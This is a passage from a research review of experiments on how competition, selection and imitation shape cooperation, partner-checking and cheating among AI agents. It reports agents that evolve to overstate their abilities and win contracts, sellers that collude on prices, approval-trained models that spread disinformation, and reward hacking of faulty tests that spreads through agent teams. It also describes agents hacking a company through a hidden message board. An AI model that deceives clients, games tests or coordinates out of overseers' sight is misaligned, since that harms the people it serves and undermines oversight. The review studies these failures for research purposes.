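The table shows average payoffs as a percentage of the gain from full cooperation, first with all six models equally common and then after 1,000 steps of selection.

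| Arrangement | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with the record of earlier partners too | 23% | Not tested |

Without any arrangement to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. Selection therefore raised or lowered cooperation depending on whether the rules made it profitable.

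Reputation did poorly even without selection. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply the same selection procedure to it, because the procedure needs a fixed payoff for each pairing and agents changed partners every round. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record. Showing them more of the partner's history weakened cooperation, whereas in the donor game a shorter record had weakened it. The results differ possibly because agents in the donor game could inherit tested rules for using the record, while agents in this study had to work out their own.

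Mediators and contracts also had failures, which the averages after selection don't show. The agents designed these arrangements themselves and voted on them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently use the winning mediator, and GPT-4o's mediators often failed in the more complicated games. In the trust game, most models' contracts made cooperation the best choice only 50 to 67% of the time. Selection produced part of the rise to 100% by removing the models that handled the arrangements badly.

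GPT-4o therefore lost under both kinds of rules, first because it cooperated without protection and then because it used the protection poorly. This is some of the best evidence here that competition can preserve the social ability to make and use agreements. But the study charged agents nothing for enforcement. In the contract above, cooperation raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so a fee of more than 1 per agent would leave each one worse off than it would be without the contract.

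### Agents that read each other's programs

Letting agents inspect a partner's program before it acts can also make cooperation safer, which is the idea behind the program equilibrium in section 3. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this idea in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using agents built on the model Kimi K2. The agents wrote programs that could read the opposing program, saw the results, and rewrote their programs for the next round. Each pairing had ten runs, with ten rounds of rewriting in each run.

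The agents came in three types that differed only in their instructions. The first was told to maximise its payoff, the second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the third to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into a replicator equation, starting with equal numbers of each type.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type were stable once common, so the winner depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins, and each has a colour and loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. Plain payoff maximisers eliminated both other types in this game, whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while the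 Coin Game also requires planning movements on a grid.

Deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. However, these results all come from only one model and ten runs per pairing. The replicator equation treats the average payoffs as exact, so it does not show how far the boundary between the two stable outcomes might move with more data.

The agents' programs also read their opponents' code much less after the first round, while the agents kept adapting to their opponents' past behavior. The agents had replaced one source of information with another, much as the models in Chen's game replaced checks with a partner's record. But they learned to do this within a run, and reading code did not lower their scores, so selection against an ability that lowers scores cannot explain the change.

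### Survival pressure and mate choice

Competition can also be harsher or milder. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) drew on a psychological law that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Sixteen agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack one another or rest. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died when it ran out. Pasichnyk raised this amount to increase the pressure.

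| Food used per turn | Trades | Turns before the game ended | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure. The total number of trades fits this, but the low total at the highest pressure level in the table mostly reflects agents dying early. That game lasted only 20 turns, and its agents traded about twice as often per turn as those under the lowest pressure. Every level except the lowest also had only one run, so the peak at level 5 could be due to chance. In an earlier series of runs that also varied the food supply, games at still higher pressure ended within 5 to 12 turns and social behaviour disappeared.

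In another run, agents competed for mates instead of food. Food was easy to obtain, and eight agents could propose reproduction to eight others, which decided whether to accept. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in a run where agents used the same amount of food but could not reproduce. Twelve of 19 agents were alive at the end, compared with 3 of 16 in the run without reproduction.

This comparison also rests on a single mate-choice run, and the form of competition was not the only thing that changed. The grid was smaller, and the game lasted 40 turns instead of 60. Pasichnyk reports that mate choice produced communication that was absent under survival pressure, but the agents could send messages only in the mate-choice version. They also traded less in that version, 6 times compared with 11 under survival pressure.

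Neither version selected for cooperation across generations. Offspring inherited physical attributes such as strength and speed, but only three were born, and no strategies passed from one game to the next. The simulation therefore tests how an existing model responds to pressure, but not what would happen to its descendants.

### Cooperation without running costs

The studies differ in what they allow to evolve.

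| Study | What varies | What a copy inherits | What decides which agents last or spread | Comparison without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Advice, which new agents rewrite | Being among the richest half | None |
| Willis and colleagues; Zúñiga Bolívar | Three attitudes | The attitude | Payoff, plus random removal | Starting shares |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Model and instruction | Both, with rare random changes | Imitation of better earners | 50% collective, from equal random changes |
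| Huynh and colleagues | Five models | The model | Imitation of better earners | A model picked at random |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six models or versions | The model or version | Earning above the average | Starting shares |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Three instructions | The instruction | Earning above the average | Starting shares |
| Pasichnyk | Physical attributes | Attributes, in the mate-choice run only | Food, or acceptance by a mate | None |

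Most of these experiments change only the proportions of predefined agent types. They can show that aggressive agents displace cooperative ones, but not that a line of agents gradually stops checking its partners, because agents that check less cannot arise. Only the donor game let agents write new strategies in every generation. It is also the selection experiment that most needs a control for bias in how agents rewrite strategies.

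More importantly, none of the games lowers an agent's payoff for consulting a record, remembering a partner or following a complicated strategy. In section 3's notation, *k* is zero, so vigilance alone never makes an agent earn less than an unconditional cooperator. One tenth-generation strategy in the donor game included a rule for the last 14% of rounds. Agents could never apply the rule because they did not know when the game would end, but dropping it would not have raised their payoff.

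The results therefore concern dispositions more than the loss of capacities. Even if an aggressive instruction spreads, the same model can still cooperate when given a different one. When whole models compete, as in the work of Tewolde and colleagues, selection can remove abilities from the population, but the payoffs don't include the cost of running the models.

Results for two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before acting and one that didn't, suggest how much this could matter. After selection, the reasoning version earned 98% of the gain from full cooperation with contracts and 99% with mediators, while the other earned essentially 100% with both. Even a small charge for reasoning would therefore favour the version without it when contracts or mediators are available. In repeated play, the reasoning version earned 97% and the other 91%, so it might have stayed ahead despite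 a modest charge, though the margin of error is about as large as the difference.

A direct test could charge donors in the donor game a small fee each time they looked at a recipient's record, and let new agents write strategies that never looked. In a second set of populations, researchers would choose survivors at random. After several generations, they could make the record free again and add an agent that never gives. If the selected populations had stopped looking but quickly started again, they would have lost the habit of looking but kept the ability.

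## Experiments in which AI agents compete for money, contracts or approval

In the cooperation games in section 7, agents can consult records and assess their partners for free. But customers usually pay for AI by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Pilgrim and colleagues built the arithmetic market mentioned in section 1 to find out what evolves when agents have to pay for the tokens they use.

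### The arithmetic market

Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote, with no fine for wrong answers.

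An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation on its prompt. No agent knew the payment rule, got feedback or remembered earlier rounds, and Claude rewrote the prompts without knowing the rule either, so nobody in the market could plan around the incentives. In the neutral control, which had no money, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

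The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens ruined the agents' accuracy, but nothing in that market depended on accuracy. Selection was harsh from the start. The average agent in the first round spent 309 units to earn 100, so it could last about five rounds at that rate. Only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens made a profit, and the average agent was still losing 60 units in the final round, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

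The estimated effects of fines and token charges depend on the baseline. Compared with the first round, fines raised accuracy by 57 percentage points and token charges lowered it by 27. Compared with the last round of the neutral runs, fines raised accuracy by 27 points and token charges lowered it by 57. Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, which worked against the token charge and may have added to the gain under fines.

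The second comparison is fairer for the token market, which replaced about as many agents per round as the neutral runs did (1.99 against 2). The market with fines replaced only 0.74, so rewriting had less chance to raise accuracy there, and the effect of the fines is probably larger than 27 points. The rise in tokens under fines is the only change that Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute to selection, because the neutral runs ended nearly as high.

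Accuracy fell because of how the model does arithmetic. The researchers had switched off its separate thinking mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps and paying for them. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral runs (0.78), so the link comes from the model and not from either market. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits of the kind described in section 1.

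The token charge also eliminated most family lines. Of the 20 founding agents in each run, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, compared with 5.1 under fines and 1.3 under the token charge. In eight of the ten token runs, every surviving agent descended from one founder. Turnover can't explain the difference between the token and neutral runs, because both replaced agents at the same rate. Any other feature of the winning founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity.

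### Why this does not settle the fate of partner-checking

The token market suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which no other agent depended on, since agents did not talk, trade or use one another's answers. There was no public good, so there was no free riding. Customers paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In section 3's terms, careful work did have a cost here (*k* was above zero) but no benefit to the agent. Any costly ability should decline under those rules.

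A population can drop a useful ability within 25 rounds without any agent intending it, and that result does carry over. Checking a partner's figures also takes tokens, so a market that charged for tokens and did not penalize errors would very probably remove checking too. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems face a charge or limit on tokens. They expect agents that do poor work to fare worse where customers verify it, but in some fields verification is impossible or nobody bothers.

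The market with fines provides weak evidence in the other direction. Some of its evolved prompts told agents to double-check their calculations, which shows that an instruction to check can survive when the agent pays for its own mistakes. But the instruction concerned the agents' own work. The researchers also chose the phrase as an example, so it doesn't show how common such instructions became.

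### A market with token costs and partners who can leave

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest running a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. In their averages, a careful agent writes 443 tokens per answer and is right 94% of the time, while a quick one writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. At one unit per token, the careful agent spends 283 more units per answer but makes 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers, so it would come out ahead if the fine for a mistake were more than 283/0.84, or about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough, but customers would then have to pay at least 473 units per answer, up from 100, to keep even the careful agent from going bankrupt.

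The risk of losing customers may deter carelessness as a fine would. Suppose a customer leaves after noticing any wrong answer, and the agent loses whatever it takes to find a new one. The careful agent wins if that loss is more than 337 units, or more than 674 if customers check only half of their answers. If new customers are always waiting, the agent loses nothing when one leaves, and the quick agent wins.

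Such a market would still test only whether agents do careful work themselves. To test a social capacity, researchers could split each problem between two agents. A supplier would calculate one of the products, and a buyer would calculate the other, subtract and sell the result. The buyer could spend tokens on recalculating the supplier's number. Researchers would vary whether agents are charged for tokens and whether buyers can switch suppliers, and run a neutral control for each version.

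If competition removes whatever is expensive, buyers should stop checking whenever tokens cost money. If Millidge is right, they should keep checking where a check lets them drop a bad supplier and bad suppliers are common enough. The results could mislead the researchers in two ways. Recalculating a product uses the same written steps as calculating it the first time, so checking might decline only because all reasoning does. Checking might also rise and fall in the cycle described in section 3, and a run of 25 rounds could end halfway through that cycle, so the run should finish with a test in which some suppliers are faulty.

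### Bidders that oversell themselves

Agents that know they are competing and can change their own instructions may find other ways to win. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and others, *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which agents bid for contracts. After bidding, each agent reflected on how it had done and rewrote its system instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts but harmed clients who hired them for work they could not do.

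This looks like the failure of honest signalling that section 4 predicts when a liar loses nothing by lying. Honesty might have been more profitable if the client had tested bidders or refused to rehire those that failed. So the result shows that deception can win contracts, but not that it would keep winning them in a market where clients learn from experience.

Tian's *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), which the same review mentions, found an apparently opposite result. A language model wrote strategic advice for two competing sellers, and the sellers used it to coordinate their prices. Competition for money had strengthened an ability to coordinate, at the buyers' expense. Someone who checked only whether the sellers could cooperate would have counted this as a success.

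### Models trained to win approval

Competition can also change a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. The training made the models somewhat better at this but worsened their conduct.

| Setting | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
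| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful. In the social media experiment, disinformation nearly tripled while engagement rose modestly, though disinformation may still have been rare. Simulated audiences may also be persuaded by different things than people are.

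It is unclear from the percentages whether deception caused the gains. Disinformation may have attracted the audience, or it may have accompanied a livelier style that attracted them. If audiences reward the false claims themselves, only better fact-checking by the audience or the platform would help. If the claims are a side effect of the style, developers could penalise them during training and perhaps keep most of the gain.

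### Selection in a population and learning by one agent

Agents reportedly "evolved" or adapted in all these experiments, but through different processes. In the arithmetic market, each agent's prompt stayed fixed, and the average changed because some agents were replaced. In the bidding arena, the same agents stayed and chose to write differently. An agent can also learn to cheat from a teammate, without selection or retraining.

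In the Price equation from section 1, the covariance term is zero if every bidder continues as one revised version of itself, because all bidders leave the same number of copies. In that case, the whole rise in deception comes from the second term, the changes made during copying. In the arithmetic market, by contrast, rewriting took place without knowledge of the payment rule, so a consistent difference from the neutral runs has to start with selection.

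Although there is only one model, training its weights counts as selection rather than learning if the population is the model's possible answers, as in section 1. A deceptive answer is just as deceptive whichever version of the model gives it, so the second term is zero and all of the change is selection among answers. Soubki and colleagues tested this first on a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. An unrewarded trait spread if it tended to occur in good answers and declined if it tended to occur in bad ones. If no answer had the trait, training could not amplify it. By the same logic, training cannot strengthen a habit of checking partners in a model that never checks them.

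How fast a capacity could disappear depends on whether agents change through selection or learning. In the model by Lo and Zhao, natural selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare at first, because the few agents that have it must first multiply. Inherited learning removes this delay. Selection can spread boasting through a population of honest bidders only after a boastful variant appears by chance, whereas a bidder that reflects on why it lost can think of boasting by itself. But learning can also restore a capacity quickly. For example, a buyer that has stopped checking its suppliers can start again the day after it loses money to a bad one.

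### The socialization model

A lineage of agents can do best by keeping a behaviour that makes most of its members worse off. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with a model in which each copy of an agent either completes its task or observes a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action each leave *m* copies, and the others leave none.

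Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. An agent that always chooses the task has the best chance of being rewarded. If all the copies do so, however, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task and the environment rewards it with probability *p*, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

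log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*. The next table applies the formula with *m* = 2.

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction |

The conduct action could be checking a supplier that all the copies use. If the supplier fails in one generation out of five, a lineage in which a fifth of the copies check outlasts one that has stopped checking to save money. The models in section 3 don't include this way of surviving, which requires neither repeated partners nor punishment.

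Keeping a minority of checkers is an advantage only when the copies share the same risk. If each copy had its own supplier and the failures were independent, some copies would always survive, and never checking would be best. When the risk is common to all copies in only half of the generations, the best share of copies doing the task without checking rises from 80% to 88%. In practice, an operator whose agents all fail on the same day can usually change the prompt and start again, which also reduces the advantage of keeping checkers.

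A lineage can reach the right mixture by learning which action the environment rewards in each situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization when people provide the rewards, and they contrast it with giving fixed weights to the task and the rule. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task overrides the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. Such an agent might skip its checks on the largest contracts, where an error does the most damage.

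Later training can undo socialization. Suppose an agent chooses between good conduct and finishing a task in proportion to how often each has been rewarded, starting with one imaginary reward for each. After people reward good conduct 100 times in a row, it chooses the task about 1% of the time (1/102). If developers then move it to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, it chooses the task about 10% of the time after 10 rounds and half the time after 100. Twice as much experience with people would double the number of rounds needed to reach half, but violations would still appear long before that. An agent that remembered only the last 50 rounds would reach half after 25, however long people had trained it.

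Brennan and colleagues therefore see a use for outright prohibitions, which later experience cannot weaken. A prohibition is worth having when one violation can end a deployment, but a mistaken prohibition also stays in force. They also ran experiments with small neural networks, in which both the training target and the memory of past experience affected the results. They do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

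Their model helps explain the arithmetic market. Charging for tokens without penalizing errors rewarded only one behavior, and most runs ended with the descendants of one founder that did it well. If customers had begun to reject wrong answers in round 26, few agents would have been ready.

### Which traits spread during training

Developers who want to keep a social capacity need to know in advance whether training will remove it. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses this for reinforcement learning by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on different models and training set-ups, and published it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026.

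One such pressure could come from varied training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that a model works out what its grader will reward and provides it.

An example with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each batch of training makes a rewarded strategy 1% more common relative to unrewarded ones. A trick that works in only one environment starts out ten times as common as reward-seeking, which works in all of them. After 1,000 batches in that one environment, both have multiplied about 21,000-fold, and the trick is still ten times as common. If the 1,000 batches are instead split evenly among ten environments, the trick is rewarded in only 100 batches and multiplies 2.7-fold, while reward-seeking still multiplies 21,000-fold and ends up more than 700 times as common.

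In the toy model, too, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if training was varied enough. Varied training might also favor a general habit of checking partners, but only if checking improves the score in most environments. A reward-seeking agent would check partners when it expected the grader to reward checking, and might stop otherwise.

Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more with their grader when they believed that the grader and their users wanted different things. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the effect may exist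 in one and not the other. Neither experiment compared more and less varied training, so neither tests the hypothesis about variety.

Forecasts for particular behaviours look more practical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a replicator-type equation, like the one in section 7, that uses two measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins: how common a behaviour already is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The developers fitted a single learning constant to one run and compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The misbehaviour's initial frequency alone was a less accurate guide, because that frequency could change dramatically during training.

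A developer could apply the same method to partner-checking. Before training, they would count how often the model checks a partner's figures and compare the scores of answers with and without a check. If answers with a check score lower, the equation would predict that the model will check less often as training proceeds. The lower scores might arise because the reward penalises length and the partners in training never make mistakes. Adding some unreliable partners to the training tasks could then reverse the difference in scores before the model stopped checking.

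## How AI agents trust, check and cheat when they work together

The studies in this section cover how existing models work in teams, deal with unreliable partners and respond to seeing teammates cheat. None of them tests how selection affects trust or checking. The results still matter for Millidge's argument that agents which cannot coordinate will lose, because it depends on coordination being hard enough that some agents do it badly and useful enough that those agents fall behind.

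### Whether coordination is hard for current agents

Some kinds of coordination are easy for AI agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

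Writing software together was much harder. Anthropic gave swarms of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files and still got most of its changes into the game.

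Groups also made poor use of facts that only one member knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that each knew alone favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of other models were right only 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

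In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss more generally. They took 32 tasks that one agent can usually solve and gave each of two copies of a model half the information. The "tax" is how much lower the pair scores than one copy with all the information. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half their score. Stronger models lost less, but even the best scored lower in pairs.

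Agents in failed pairs tended to make claims that neither had grounds for, not ask for missing facts, not put the two halves together, or accept a partner's answer without working it out again. Adding instructions about these four failures to the prompt closed a substantial part of the gap. So the models could coordinate better than they did, and some of the problem lay in their dispositions, which section 1 distinguishes from capacities.

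### Teams compared with a single agent

Coordinating well brings no advantage if one agent could have done the job alone for the same money. Many comparisons overstate the benefit of teams because the team uses more computing. In one worked example in *PACE* (2026), a team answered 70% of questions correctly and a single agent 60%, but the team used 7.2 times as many tokens. The single agent might have caught up by answering several times and keeping its most common answer.

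*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) removed this advantage by giving a team and a single agent the same number of model calls. An automatic search for better prompts raised the team's success rate by 11.2 percentage points and the single agent's by 9.7, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent.

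According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams tend to do better on work that splits into separate parts and can do worse when each step depends on the last. Searching for security flaws splits easily. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 software projects together, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token. But about half of the team's flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the code that both searched, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

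An agent that does the whole job itself has no partner to check, much as bacteria that took up haem didn't need a neighbour's pyoverdine. If single agents become good enough, coordination could decline through disuse, even if no agent cheats. Coordination would last longer where one agent can't do the job alone, for instance because the information belongs to several companies, or where the customer needs the work quickly.

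Large teams of agents can be very fast. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days and used three times as many tokens. The larger team also had a newer model and 47 proved results from the earlier project, so the gain wasn't due to size alone.

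### How much agents check a partner they know

In Chen's survival game, four agents try to escape from a room. Each holds one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the password consists of all four answers. An agent can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. If an agent offers the right password, all survivors escape and keep their remaining coins. A wrong password kills the agent that offered it, and if no agent offers one, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three of the agents use the model under test, and the fourth, D, follows a script so that the researcher can decide when D is wrong.

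The table shows the average number of checks per game by the model's agents. The first column is for agents with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
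| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

After one early failure by D, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory, but the two Claude models and GPT-5.1 kept at least two thirds of their reduction in checking. Chen's claim that one early failure "largely prevents" the reduction is therefore true of Gemini but not of the other three. These averages come from only five series of games per model with a reliable D, ten with a D that failed, and at least 50 separate games without memory.

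Chen treats reduced checking as trust because an agent that skips a check is relying on its partner, and a wrong answer can be fatal. Comparing each model with its own memoryless version accounts for some models being more cautious than others. Agents can't learn D's answers in advance because the puzzles change every game.

Sonnet's choice of whom to check is better evidence than its total number of checks that the agents had learned more than to save coins. The total was equally low whether or not D had failed once. But after D failed in the first two games, 57% of Sonnet's checks went to D's puzzle. When the two failures were four games apart, only 24% did, about what D would get if Sonnet spread its checks evenly. Saving coins alone would give Sonnet no reason to single out D. Sonnet also seems to have done more than count failures, since D failed twice in both cases.

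GPT-5.1 earned the most coins whatever D did, though its lead over Sonnet was tiny when D failed three times. It checked little, but after D failed once, 48% of its checks were on D, up from 7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and always earned the least. In the games with an unreliable D, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody had offered a password.

If scores decided which models were copied, this game would favour checking a few suspects over checking everybody. It does not show that any checking would survive, because every model in the test checked at least sometimes. The vigilance threshold in section 3 implies that a model that never checks should win if failures are rare enough. The game also penalises hesitation unusually heavily, whereas a buyer of financial reports can often wait a day for a second opinion.

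### When talking and helping use up an agent's budget

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) ran an experiment in which each token an agent wrote used up some of its energy. The five agents were small models, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters each, and they earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out shut down until another agent donated some. Before each of 30 rounds, the agents recommended jobs to one another, because two agents that answered the same question correctly had to share the reward.

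The researchers then removed these discussions. When each agent was trying to maximise its own energy, clashes over the same job rose from 12.8 to 21 per run. But the largest model stayed active for 15.6 rounds on average, up from 5.2, and the second largest for 27.2, up from 14. For these two models, the discussions used more energy than they were worth. Where tokens use up energy, selection could therefore favour agents that skip such discussions.

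The discussions may not have prevented many clashes. With more agents still active, there were more chances to clash. In a version where larger models used no more energy per token than smaller ones, all five agents held discussions and stayed active to the end, but still clashed 19 times per run. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy had less reason to avoid clashes.

Whether agents helped each other depended on what the researchers told them to maximise. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the main version. When the goal was the group's total energy, 29% of one small model's actions were donations. Most donations went to the two large models, which kept running out again. The small model had never shut down when maximising its own energy, but under the group goal it shut down in two of five runs, and all five models used more energy than they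 earned. If agents that ran out were replaced by copies of those that didn't, donors would probably become rarer. Five runs of small models can't show how stronger ones would behave, and a better model might choose more carefully whom to help.

Rivalry between groups may encourage cooperation within them. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a tournament and compared repeated play, competition between groups, and the two together. Agents cooperated more when the two were combined, mostly with members of their own group, though the size of the increase varied by model. This resembles Millidge's claim that cooperative groups beat loners, but the agents were responding to a rival group, and no group died out or multiplied. Cooperation limited to an agent's own group would also be little use to a buyer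 choosing a supplier from another company.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents learn from what their teammates do, including cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem.

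When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team members cheated when theirs did not.

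From the second round on, agents could look at a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw cheating that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code, it turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, and Vaid has not yet tried deleting it from the record.

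Warnings worked better, especially early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. A warning takes tokens to write and protects everybody, so it is a public good. The researcher arranged for the warnings, so these results don't show how often agents would write them if they had to use their own tokens.

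Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and the record didn't show whether its work had been accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not all of this was copying, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail the test.

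The results do not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Imitation compared with selection

Imitation can change a population much faster than selection usually does. In section 1's example, careless agents left 11% more copies per round than careful ones. Cheating in the networks rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, which would take about 12 rounds at that rate of selection. In Vaid's teams, a single look at the record was enough to make the difference between 4% and 94%, a rise that would take selection about 56 rounds.

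But the change mostly did not outlast the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights had not changed, so an operator could undo most of the damage by clearing the record. The damage would be harder to undo if developers trained the next model on accepted work that included cheats, because training would then reward cheating.

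Vaid's agents cheated on a test, not on one another, and none had to decide whether to trust a teammate, so it is a guess that similar behavior would lead to a loss of trust. If careless work can spread among suppliers in an afternoon, the share of bad partners could pass the vigilance threshold before buyers noticed. Buyers that still had the habit of checking could respond at once, but those that had lost it to competition during a quiet period could not. Imitation and selection could therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

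Something similar may have happened outside an experiment. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. They coordinated through a hidden message board, and one agent justified continuing with the words "peers doing it". Anderson cautions that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

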